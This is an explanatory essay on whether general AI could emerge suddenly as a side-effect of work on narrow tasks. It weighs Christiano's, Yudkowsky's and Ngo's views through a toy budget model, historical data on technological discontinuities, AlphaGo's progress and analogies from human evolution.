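# Would work on narrow tasks produce general intelligence suddenly, as a side-effect?

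## The argument and the first reply to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do well across the whole range of tasks people do. Most AI systems in history have done well at only one or a few. Forecasters have disagreed for years about whether AGI would arrive gradually, with each year's systems doing somewhat more than the last year's, or suddenly, in what they call a fast takeoff. One argument for a fast takeoff is that researchers work on particular tasks, such as chess or translation, and make gradual progress on those. On this argument, they aren't working on general intelligence at all, so it appears all at once as a by-product. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) and replied that people will notice AGI on its way and work on it directly.

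### Terms

A narrow task is a task with its own measure of success. Filtering junk mail is a narrow task because we can judge a filter by counting the junk it lets through and the real letters it blocks. Chess, translation and a fixed set of mathematics problems are also narrow tasks, however hard they may be. General ability is the capacity to do well across many tasks, including ones a system has not been trained for. For example, within a month, a good new hire in a small office is handling complaints and has worked out the holiday rota, though she learned neither at school. The entry on *general intelligence* at LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long interest in AI, gives the example that bees are born able to make hives and beavers with an instinct for dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with honeycomb bracing inside it.

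AGI is an AI system with general ability at about the human level or above. A firm could give such a system any desk job and expect it to learn the work as a person would. People disagree on the definition. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, consider one common version, an AI that can do everything a human can do, and ask whether humans are that general themselves. The side-effect argument depends little on the exact definition, because it is about how general ability rises, and that ability could rise suddenly to a point below the human level or well above it.

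The target is whatever measure researchers, a training process or natural selection is pushing up. If a shop pays its staff by the sale, for example, its target is the number of sales. A side-effect is a change in some other quality caused by work on the target. A bicycle courier rides to deliver parcels, and gets fit as a side-effect.

A jump, which most writers on the subject call a discontinuity, is a rise well above the past trend. The usual measure of its size comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. It is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement as the single advance. If a runner has been taking one second a year off her time and then takes off six in one season, she has made a jump of six years.

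AI Impacts' own example is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and the rating of its best program climbed fairly evenly from the 1980s on, apart from a jump in 2007 that AI Impacts put at a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate. The group's later *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) dates the same jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. AI Impacts explains that some of the rise came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to much faster test computers at about the time a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The software did improve too, since two other rating lists that kept their hardware also showed a large rise around then. The size of the jump in years therefore depends on judgements about where the trend line runs and what counts as the same test, so a difference of a year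 or so between two such estimates means little.

AI Impacts deals separately with cases where a quantity goes from zero to something. The first scooter of a given brand raises the number of those scooters from zero to one, which is an infinitely large jump arithmetically but an uninteresting one. Treating AGI as simply present or absent makes the same mistake, because it would then have to arrive in a single step whatever came before it. The side-effect argument has to be about something that comes in degrees, namely how well systems do across many tasks.

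A jump in that quantity would give people less warning of trouble and make it easier for one developer to pull far ahead. AI Impacts lists a "decisive strategic advantage" (a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals) among the outcomes that a jump makes more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that a slower takeoff makes it less important to get every technical detail right beforehand and more important to be able to steer governments and companies. Sammy Martin, in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, expects that plans in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones would probably fail across a jump, because the gap between supervisor and supervised would be too wide. Martin adds that even without a jump, one project could pull far ahead during a fast but steady rise.

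### The four premises

Laid out step by step, the side-effect argument has four premises:

1. Researchers aim at narrow tasks.
2. What researchers aim at improves steadily.
3. Work on narrow tasks eventually yields general ability, at which nobody aimed.
4. General ability arrives in a jump, because nothing holds an untargeted quality to a steady course.

The argument also claims that general ability, once it appears, improves performance on the narrow tasks. For example, suppose a teacher drills a child in letters and short words and tests her every Friday. Her marks rise slowly. Then one spring she reads a whole book, which the tests had never measured. After that her marks rise quickly, because she learns new words from everything she reads. The example illustrates each step of the argument in order, but it proves nothing about machines.

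The further claim matters because general ability could otherwise jump without changing any of the scores that researchers follow. If the claim is true, the jump also raises those scores suddenly, which ends the steady progress described in premise 2. Extrapolating from the narrow scores would then work well until the jump and fail there.

Martin supports premise 2 by arguing that if a team can do something well a year from now, somebody can usually do it slightly less well a little sooner, because most technologies are made of many small innovations and work to some degree with a few of them missing. When many groups are working on a problem, one of them builds the slightly worse version. The historical record gives this some support. At the time of its first list, AI Impacts had verified only around five cases in which one advance brought more than about ten years of progress on a measure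 people cared about. But premise 2 is a tendency and has exceptions. Martin mentions powered flight, where so few people were trying that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession, and nuclear weapons, where a chain reaction is physically impossible until many pieces are in place. Chess ratings were themselves a target, and they still jumped by four or five years of progress in one step.

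Christiano himself supplies the principle behind premise 4, in the part of his essay on chimpanzees and humans. He writes that natural selection makes continuous progress on the narrow measure it optimises and can cause extremely rapid change in other measures, and he thinks human technology behaves in the same way. AI Impacts gives a more fanciful example in a footnote, the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns in the world, which could shoot up if a rich person took an interest. The group dismisses such cases, partly because the underlying technology has not changed and partly because the number would not have leapt if anybody had cared about it earlier. The first reason does not apply to general ability, since a leap in it would be a change in the technology. The second does apply, and Christiano's reply makes the same point at greater length.

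Premise 4 still has a gap. Christiano's principle is that untargeted qualities *can* change very fast. Such qualities can also improve slowly, stall, or get worse. The fact that nobody is working on general ability is a reason not to count on a smooth rise in it, but not enough reason to expect a leap. For that, the argument needs an account of how general ability grows out of narrow work, and the four premises do not contain one.

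Premise 3 has much the same gap. Work on a thousand tasks might produce only a thousand separate programs. *State of play of AI progress*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, bluntly takes a view contrary to the premise, that researchers solve the domains they focus on, and "not really by accident". It allows that skill sometimes carries over from one domain to another, in ways that are messy to track. This is one observer's judgement, and it does not settle the matter, because premise 3 requires only one sufficiently large accidental advance.

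### Christiano's reply

*Takeoff speeds* appeared on 24 February 2018 on Christiano's blog, The Sideways View. In it he argues that takeoff will be slow, meaning that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This is slow only compared with what his opponents expect. His main reason is close to the one for premise 2. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world a great deal.

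He then goes through the reasons people give for expecting something more sudden, beginning each section with a short summary of his response. The side-effect argument comes directly after the discussion of chimpanzees, under the heading "AGI will be a side-effect". His one-sentence summary is "I expect people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily."

In this sentence, Christiano rejects premise 1 by denying that general ability will remain untargeted. He accepts that targeted qualities improve steadily while untargeted ones may jump, and he relies on this idea a page earlier to explain why the rise of humans is a poor guide to the rise of AI. But once people put money and effort into general ability, researchers are targeting it, so premise 2 applies and there is no longer a special reason to expect a jump. Premise 3 then fails too, or at least the part about nobody having aimed at general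 ability.

This reply works only if people can see AGI coming and act early enough for their effort to affect the course of progress. They can see it coming only if general ability first appears in weaker but still useful forms. Christiano seems to accept that the first condition could fail. According to *Distillation Article* (2022), a rough blog summary of the essay, he treats a fast takeoff as plausible if researchers underestimate general intelligence and so do not optimise for it. The disagreement is then largely about what researchers and their funders will do. Someone could accept everything Christiano believes about how intelligence works and still reject his reply because they think the field is likely to overlook the early signs.

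### Who holds the argument

It is surprisingly hard to find anyone who makes the side-effect argument. Katja Grace of AI Impacts announced the group's list of arguments for sudden progress on the same day as Christiano's essay. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that he had had "basically the same idea at the same time", and she asked readers who believed in a sudden takeoff to send in any argument she had missed. The side-effect argument is not among the eleven listed on AI Impacts' page.

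The closest thing to it there concerns AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned several board games with a single design. Some people had told AI Impacts that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play many games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim, but asked in reply whether anyone had cared enough about that ability to work on it before. If nobody had, AlphaZero would be a small example of premise 4, and for the same reason it would be poor evidence about qualities that people do pursue.

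Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, also rejects the argument, and he rejects premise 1 as firmly as Christiano does. In September 2021 he went through Christiano's essay heading by heading, in a written exchange that the two later published. In response to "AGI will be a side-effect", he wrote that he had never expected this, except in the obvious sense that researchers develop a lot of contributing technology while they work on other things. He thought it "rather easier to build an AGI on purpose than by accident", and he expected it to come from an explicit AGI project, probably as a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. Earlier in the commentary he remarked that people were already trying for generality, with MuZero (a successor to AlphaZero) and GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020).

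The two men disagree about premise 2. Yudkowsky thinks a quality can still improve suddenly when people are pursuing it directly. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added little new technique to what the field already had but still broke the trend in Go performance. He draws a similar lesson from the step between chimpanzees and humans. *Takeoff speeds* could therefore refute the side-effect argument completely without affecting his position. A jump could also happen in another way that doesn't depend on premise 1. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that all general intelligence follows a single underlying principle. It describes this as a real disagreement between most AI researchers and a few others, including Yudkowsky, though it doesn't claim to speak for him. If there is such a principle, whoever finds it might gain a great deal at once,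 and it would matter little whether they had been looking for it.

A critic wrote the argument down, and the opponent one would expect to defend it declined to, so this may not be its best version. A better one may be that of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who comes closest to defending the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Ngo finds it "not implausible" that people will build AGI by optimising systems for whichever tasks are easiest to measure and seem to demand high intelligence, in the hope that the skills generalise, and he gives GPT-3 as a case where this had already happened. He describes his arguments as speculative and says that writing them up moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. But he gave only a 30 per cent chance that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AIs, which is much lower than Christiano's reply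 requires.

Ngo's version changes premise 1, and the reply does not obviously answer the changed premise. Researchers may openly want general ability but still train their systems on narrow tasks, because those are the tasks they can score. Everyone could then see AGI coming and invest heavily in it, as Christiano expects, and general ability could still arrive as a side-effect of training on narrow tasks.

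## How an untargeted quality can jump while the targeted score climbs steadily

The four premises don't explain how general ability could jump while the scores researchers track climb steadily. A toy model can show how this could happen. The model is only an illustration, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and it doesn't come from any published work.

### Two ways to spend a budget

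Suppose a research field works on 20 tasks, including chess, translation and reading X-rays. It has a yearly budget, B, and its target is the total score across them. Each year it spends the whole budget on one of two routes.

On the task-by-task route, researchers split the budget B equally among 20 tasks and write a separate program for each. Each program's score is the square root of the money spent on it, so four times the money only doubles the score. The total score is 20 × √(B/20), or √(20B).

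On the general route, researchers build one learning system and use it on all 20 tasks. They must first spend a fixed amount, F, on computers and data, which adds no points by itself. Each unit of money beyond F adds two points, so the total score is 2(B − F). This extra money is also the model's measure of general ability, because it pays for a system that can take on any of the tasks. Nobody in the field values that ability for its own sake, so researchers would build it only to raise the total score.

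With F at 60, the two routes compare as follows:

| Yearly budget | Score, task by task | Score, general route | Spending beyond F on the general route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 34.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 37.4 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 90 | 42.4 | 60 | 30 |
| 100 | 44.7 | 80 | 40 |

A field that can see both columns of scores works task by task until its budget reaches 80, and then switches. Its score does not jump, because both routes give 40 at that point, but it starts to grow faster. An extra unit of budget adds 0.25 points just before the switch and 2 points just after it. General ability goes from 0 to 20 in a single step. So premises 2 and 4 can both be true of the same field, and anyone who had followed only the score would have had no warning of the jump in general ability. General ability then raises the narrow scores quickly, but without the sudden rise that the side-effect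 argument claims.

The score itself jumps if nobody thinks of the general route in time. If researchers discover it only when the budget has reached 100, their score leaps from about 45 to 80. The jump comes from an overhang, which is the unused potential that builds up while people overlook a useful idea. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to have a sales department. When the chief executive finally starts one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight.

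If the field's budget had been growing by 10 a year, the field would have needed another 22 years on the old route to score 80. A straight line drawn from the latest rate of growth would put the same leap at about 16 years.

Now suppose that people have anticipated general ability, as Christiano expects, and have already done all the groundwork, so F has fallen to 0. The general route overtakes the other at a budget of only 5, and general ability rises from 0 to 5 at the switch. After that it grows evenly with the budget.

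Finally, suppose the field can split its budget between the routes and the two scores are added together, but its funders move money only one unit at a time and undo any move that lowers the score. At a budget of 100, with F back at 60, moving the first unit lowers the score from 44.7 to 44.5, so they undo it. If they kept going, the score would fall to about 28 after 60 units and return to its starting level after about 70. This field never pays F, however large its budget becomes. General ability never appears, so it can't jump, and premise 3 fails.

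### Which assumptions matter

The fixed cost causes the jump in general ability. If a well-informed field can divide its money freely between the routes and move any amount at once, general ability still jumps from 0 to about 17 when F is 60. When F is 0 there is no jump, because the field keeps a little over one unit for separate programs and puts the rest into general methods. The jump of 5 in the foresight case therefore comes only from the rule that the field must choose one route. A larger fixed cost makes the jump larger, but multiplying F by five only roughly doubles it.

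General ability would jump even without the square root. If task-by-task work raised the score by a steady half point per unit of budget, the routes would still tie at a budget of 80, and general ability would still go from 0 to 20. The score's growth rate would rise fourfold instead of eightfold.

The score's even climb depends on researchers noticing when the routes tie, and on the general route being possible by then. If they don't notice, the overhang appears. The same leap from 45 to 80 could also happen even if nobody has missed anything. For example, the general route might be physically impossible without a machine that the field can't afford until its budget reaches 100, even if everyone knows about the machine and is waiting for it.

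The funders who move one unit at a time fail partly because, in the model, F, the cost of groundwork, has to be paid again every year. Real groundwork often lasts. If it also lasted in the model, a field could set aside 5 units a year and pay for all of it in 12 years, as long as its funders accepted a slightly lower score in the meantime.

The model also relates progress to spending, while people usually track progress over time. If the budget rose from 80 to 120 within one year, the score would rise from 40 to 120 that year, even though each unit of money still added two points.

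The model cannot support premise 3, because it assumes that general methods exist and that they eventually beat separate programs on those programs' own tasks. Given that assumption, it shows that the targeted score can climb steadily while an untargeted quality jumps. We would need evidence to tell whether targeted scores really do climb steadily.

### How often targeted measures jump

AI Impacts revised its view that jumps of more than ten years' progress are rare after searching beyond its first short list. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports on 38 technological trends and finds ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once on some measure, well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. About a third of the trends contained at least one jump this large, and on average a trend had one per thousand years. She concludes that jumps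 are "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common.

Even a third is probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2021) explains that it mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its rates are a loose upper bound.

For premise 2, the kind of measure that jumps matters more than the overall rate of jumps. AI Impacts separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, which are good to have but not the main point, from measures of performance, which are close to the main point. Of the 16 product features it studied, 11 had at least one jump of more than a century, but none of the six performance measures did. If we count every jump of more than ten years, the figures are 13 of 16 and two of six. We would expect this pattern if people mostly work on performance and let features follow,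 and it is the best historical support for premise 2. But six trends are very few, and Grace still lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them.

The Paris Gun is one of the individual cases that fit well. The German army built it in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away and frighten its inhabitants. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record that Grace knows of was around one mile. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 227 years in the altitude that people could reach. The army wanted range, and the altitude was a side-effect. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload, so it may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

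The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The size of the jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to earlier ships. Grace estimates that the jump equaled around 400 years of progress if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if they had been growing along a steeper curve, which fits the naval records better.

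Travel across the Atlantic fits premise 2 badly, because speed jumped there even though people wanted it. The fastest regular liner held a title, the Blue Riband, yet the first non-stop flight, in 1919, went about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Grace explains the jump by a threshold in another quality, range. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, which liners would match by 1909, so a crossing at that speed in 1903 would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But no aeroplane could then fly the 1,600 miles or so. Aircraft got steadily faster while they were still useless for the crossing, and when their range became long enough, all those gains in speed counted at once. The target jumped although nobody had overlooked anything, as with the machine that a field cannot afford until its budget reaches 100.

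Grace adds that someone watching the right trend could have foreseen such a jump. A ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that delivery times would fall sharply when rockets reached that range, as they did in 1957.

The model can also be compared with real fields on growth rates. Grace finds that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In the model, a well-informed field starts growing faster without a jump in its score, while a field that finds the general route late gets both. So real fields look more like the late one, or like the one waiting for its machine. The evidence is weak, because AI Impacts set out to find jumps and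 Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### Guns, bombs and value for money

AI Impacts also has a theoretical reason to expect steady progress on the things people care about most. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun would become a hundred times more useful if its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres a second instead of just under, while extra speed was otherwise worth little. A manufacturer who could make the 500-metre gun could charge a hundred times as much for it, so manufacturers would spend heavily on the project until the new gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it arrived, bullet speed would jump, but value for money would change little, because buyers would be paying a much higher price for a much better gun.

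In this example the manufacturers' target is profit, and bullet speed is a means to it. The argument therefore rules out jumps in value for money but not in technical qualities such as speed. It also assumes that the manufacturers know about the threshold at 500. If they discovered it by accident, after the price of fast guns had already fallen, there would be an overhang.

AI Impacts doesn't know how well the facts support this reasoning, but gives nuclear weapons as one example that supports it. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT, by weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The group measures this jump as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the bombs were extremely expensive, and the group finds no clear jump in destruction per dollar, though it calls the evidence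 on this weak.

A commenter under *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong post, objects to explaining the jump away like this. The commenter says people went looking for a measure on which early nuclear bombs resembled ordinary ones, and found yield per dollar. To the commenter, the important facts are that such a bomb is possible at all and that its material holds about a million times as much energy by weight as a chemical explosive. The objection has some force for AGI. A bomb's cost matters less to the people under it than how much explosive power a single aeroplane can now carry. Worries about a sudden arrival of AGI are also about what systems can do, so steady improvement in value for money would not remove them.

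### Why benchmark scores look smooth

Scores on AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with known answers) also tend to rise smoothly, and some of the smoothness may come from how researchers work. Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives an example from ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs. One of the larger advances of the period was batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network while it trains. Later models would perform much worse without it, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record error on ImageNet only from 4.94 to 4.82 per cent. Greenblatt thinks the researchers needed to beat the record in order to publish, and stopped improving their result once they had.

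If that is right, this is a small real case of a technique changing much more than its score, which rose by only an eighth of a percentage point. Greenblatt warns against inferring smooth progress in AI from smooth benchmark trends, particularly for a future in which investment is high and researchers have different incentives. A team that could earn billions from a better system would have no reason to stop just above the record. Greenblatt calls the post quick and not thorough, and it mentions one probable exception, residual networks, which seem to have beaten the record by a wide margin because doing so was easy.

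A reader could also draw the opposite lesson from this story, that when many teams compete for each record, somebody publishes every small improvement and the record rises in small steps. A commenter under Greenblatt's post accepts this but doubts that it makes the last steps before AGI any smoother. Another points out that a technology's first few innovations tend to bring the biggest jumps, as with early aeroplanes compared with today's airliners. If that is right, how reassuring ImageNet is depends on whether AGI will come from a mature technology or a new one.

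Scores can also rise with little improvement in the model's underlying quality. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game in which a designer chooses how to test models and several developers then compete. Nobody directly observes the true quality of a developer's model, and the developer can raise its score by making improvements that help only with that benchmark. The resulting scores overstate the model's quality, whereas the score in the Greenblatt post understated the value of a technique. In either case, a steady rise in scores is poor evidence of a steady rise in the quality that people hoped to measure.

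### AlphaGo and the chess engines

AlphaGo's makers were trying to win at Go, so if their program broke the trend, a target jumped. Yudkowsky had used it as an example of exactly that in his commentary on *Takeoff speeds*. About a week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky went over the figures in an online conversation. (Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts AI progress.)

Christiano began by arguing that the jump was small. Go players measure differences in strength in stones, meaning the extra stones a weaker player may place on the board at the start. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By DeepMind's own figures, the first AlphaGo to beat a professional was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, with one of those stones due to faster hardware, so the gain was close to the trend. But DeepMind's programs kept improving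 rapidly, and Christiano thought it fairer to judge the final system, which he calls AlphaZero. He put it about five years ahead of the trend.

He then repeated the calculation in Elo points, a rating scale where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. At that rate, AlphaZero's lead of about 3,200 points over the best system of 2012 was 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and some more because programs that play against themselves tend to exaggerate the rating gaps at the top. This left it seven to nine years ahead. In a later addition he settled on about ten, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5".

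Yudkowsky suspected that someone had used hindsight to pick a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable, and he said that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap by his own sense of the game. Christiano answered that a stone, as he used the term, was just a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the point about stones. The graph's date also removes most of the suspicion about hindsight, and the method can't have been badly rigged against Yudkowsky, since the corrected figure favoured him.

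So AI provides a counterexample to premise 2, a jump of about ten years' progress on a measure that researchers were openly pursuing. Christiano's defence is that there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go" before AlphaGo, which took much more engineering than any earlier attempt. In the model's terms, the budget rose sharply within a few years.

Chess is the natural comparison, because people worked on chess programs steadily for decades. Yudkowsky guessed that a graph of chess progress would show one jump for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and another for DeepMind's programs 20 years later, though he said he had no strong opinion. The Swedish rating list shows no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and its one visible step is in 2008, between the two jumps Yudkowsky guessed. This supports Christiano's explanation,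 but it compares only two games, which differ in many other ways.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI whose comments Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, disputes what we can learn from trend lines at all. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs relied on tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game. Progress with that method had stalled, and Branwen notes that in 2021 pure tree search still came nowhere near the human champions. The trend continued only because somebody found a new method. Premise 2 therefore depends on new methods arriving at about the right time. A long smooth record is evidence that they have done so in the past, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

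Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what kind of technology AGI would resemble. Christiano thinks that big jumps happen mostly early in a technology's development, when few people are working on it, and that progress becomes steadier as the technology grows into an industry. He regarded deep learning in 2021 as a typical industry that was scaling up. Yudkowsky thought that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one, and that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a better comparison. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that this was closely connected with why so few people had been working on it. If he is right that people neglect a technology mainly while it is of little use, then general ability, unlike Go before AlphaGo, would stop being neglected well before it was powerful enough for a jump to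 matter.

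## What human evolution shows

General ability has risen as a side-effect at least once, during human evolution. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, and only the human one has since built nuclear power stations. Natural selection favours traits that increase fitness, which is an animal's success in leaving descendants. No early human left more descendants by being good at nuclear physics, so the capacity for science and technology was a side-effect of selection for fitness.

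Comparing humans with chimpanzees can make the change look more abrupt than it was. Living chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and their line has also been evolving for six million years. The species in between, such as *Homo erectus*, died out, so the comparison leaves out the intermediate stages. Nobody has a record of general ability over that period, so we can't calculate how many years of earlier progress the jump equalled, as AI Impacts does for ships and explosives. Christiano and Yudkowsky still agree that the change was very fast by evolutionary standards, but they disagree about why.

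### Changing selection pressures

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up a culture, so selection put little weight on those abilities. He thinks evolution eventually produced humans only because those abilities overlap slightly with the ones a chimpanzee needs. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could remain unused for millions of years, because they would have brought few extra offspring.

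The benefits of a skill can change as a species and its surroundings change, sometimes very quickly. Once learning from others became useful, selection began to favour the abilities it requires, and they improved quickly from a low level. Ngo calls this the changing selection pressures argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

Christiano argues that even though selection favours fitness and intelligence has made humans very successful, it doesn't follow that selection was pushing towards intelligence all along. First, selection can't favour a skill now because it will help an animal's great-grandchildren. Second, selection acts on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. A woman who shows her neighbours a better way to trap fish helps the whole band, but she may raise no more children than a woman who keeps the method to herself.

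On this view, engineers, unlike evolution, select AI systems for usefulness the whole time. If a little general ability makes a system a little more useful, they will keep that ability and build on it.

Christiano adds a probability argument that limits how much the human case should raise anyone's confidence that intelligence is unusually prone to jumps, rather than developing like other technologies. Suppose that, if intelligence does develop like other technologies, his story about changing selection has a prior probability of 50 per cent, and that a leap like ours is nearly certain if the story is true. The leap then had about a 50 per cent chance even if intelligence is ordinary. Its probability under the jump hypothesis can't exceed 100 per cent, so the leap can at most double the odds in favour of that hypothesis. Someone who started at 50 per cent should end no higher than about 67.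 If the story had a prior probability of only 10 per cent, the odds could rise tenfold, and the same person could end at about 91.

In the exchange that Yudkowsky and Christiano published, Yudkowsky replies that a theory often deserves a low prior probability if it explains away the few awkward facts we have. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what that prior should be, and neither of them gave a figure in the exchange.

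### The physics student

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended Christiano's reading in a discussion with Ngo by comparing evolution to his own education. Suppose he wants to be a great physicist and studies physics for a long time, which requires a fair amount of mathematics. He then decides to do research on general relativity and needs to understand tensors better, so he takes up abstract algebra. Because of all his practice, he learns it much faster than a typical beginner. A graph of his ability in abstract algebra would show a sudden rise, while a graph of his ability in physics would not. If he had studied abstract algebra first, his ability in it would not have risen suddenly.

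Shah was trying to learn physics, so nobody would say that the rise happened because he had overlooked algebra or learned things in a strange order. He thinks we should describe evolution in the same way and ask only what it selected for. Ngo treated the late arrival of culture as an evolutionary oversight, which raises the question of whether human engineers are clever enough to avoid similar ones. Shah considers that the wrong question, because even if people were as bad at optimising as evolution is, he would still expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

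The analogy explains how an ability can jump when nobody is pursuing it, but it also slightly supports the other side. The student in Shah's analogy learns algebra quickly because physics has already taught him much of what he needs. Some AI abilities might depend on other skills in the same way, and could then improve quickly once those skills were in place, even if researchers had wanted them from the start. The student could instead have begun with algebra and learned it slowly. The dispute is over whether general ability can also start early and grow slowly.

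### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that a small change to a roughly chimpanzee-like mind can make it generalise far more widely, whatever natural selection was selecting for. He says there are places among the possible designs for a mind "where you move a bump and get a lump of capability". His reason is that natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many since humans and chimpanzees split, yet those few changes opened up many new domains to humans.

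He illustrates this with the nuclear plant. Building one requires chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and natural selection never trained any animal in each of these fields separately. It shaped human brains for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the same brains turned out to be general enough for these fields too. People then added mental tools that needed no new genes, which is why the last part of the rise was so fast.

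Yudkowsky roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the environment. He asks where we can find a primate that can drive with only ten times the accident rate of a human. The lack of such a primate is weaker evidence against Christiano's view than it seems, because our nearest relatives are extinct and nobody has bred chimpanzees to drive.

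Yudkowsky concedes that generality should develop along an "at least somewhat different" curve when people aim at it, since selection didn't aim at it in either species. He also finds it plausible that AI systems will first become general while they are still weaker than humans. But he thinks Christiano shows only that the human curve may not apply to AI, and relies on intuition rather than argument for the claim that progress is smooth by default.

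*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar objection using a map of possible designs where height represents intelligence. Evolution can move only a short distance across the map in each generation, because children resemble their parents. If height changed greatly over a short distance, the map must have a cliff. The essay adds that a process that always takes the steepest way up is more likely to meet cliffs than one that wanders at random, so aiming at intelligence might make jumps more common. A reply under the essay defends Christiano by suggesting that evolution wandered without regard to height until very recently. When it began to climb, it may have climbed continuously, at a pace fast only by evolutionary standards.

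At 25 years a generation, six million years is about 240,000 generations, which is enough for small changes to add up to a large gain in intelligence without any sudden jump. Human evolution is therefore good evidence that, at some stage, fairly small changes can produce large gains in general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that a single small change would take an AI project from narrow skills to general intelligence.

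### Why other animals lack culture

Ngo tries to make the dispute more precise by asking two questions. Are there simple changes to chimpanzees, or to other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture? And will people continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs? Christiano's reply holds only if both answers are yes. Ngo gives a yes to the first question a probability of 50 per cent, and a yes to the second 30 per cent. If the questions were independent, the probability of yes to both would be 15 per cent, though Ngo finds them hard to define and hard to separate. He doubts the second because AI researchers may overlook important ideas for a long time, as he thinks evolution may have done.

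As Shah pointed out, the first question sounds trivial, since humans did evolve from something like a chimpanzee. Ngo then explained that by a simple change he means one that moderately strong selection for culture could produce in a relatively short period, such as 100,000 years. He also proposed a thought experiment. Suppose someone breeds monkeys, always choosing the ones that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until they build one. Would their progress be much smoother than our ancestors' was? Shah thinks so, at least if the breeder can reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would look much the same.

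Ngo concentrates on culture because so much intellectual work consists of absorbing and extending what other people know. He separates it from general cognitive skills, such as memory and abstraction, and from social skills, such as recognising faces and reading emotions. Chimpanzees have pretty good general and social skills, but they seriously lack the cultural ones, which include language, imitation and teaching. Difficulty in forming words can't be the whole reason, since parrots can form them and still have nothing like a simple language. Ngo considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

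| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | An ability can become useful abruptly, even to people who are looking for it |
| Selection doesn't favour it directly | 45% | Progress will be smoother if people do select for it |
| It is too complex for animals without those other skills to acquire | 15% | An ability can rise quickly once its prerequisites are in place |

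Only the middle row supports Christiano, so Ngo's estimates lean slightly against him, by 55 to 45.

Selection may have failed to favour culture because culture involves at least two animals. A speaker needs a listener, the listener needs some protection against lies, and the speaker needs something in return for useful information. When Ngo described culture as useful, Shah asked whether a single monkey with a mutation for a little culture would have more children. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence of explicit teaching in apes. Adults mostly tolerate young apes watching them from close by, as we would expect if teaching brings an ape little reward.

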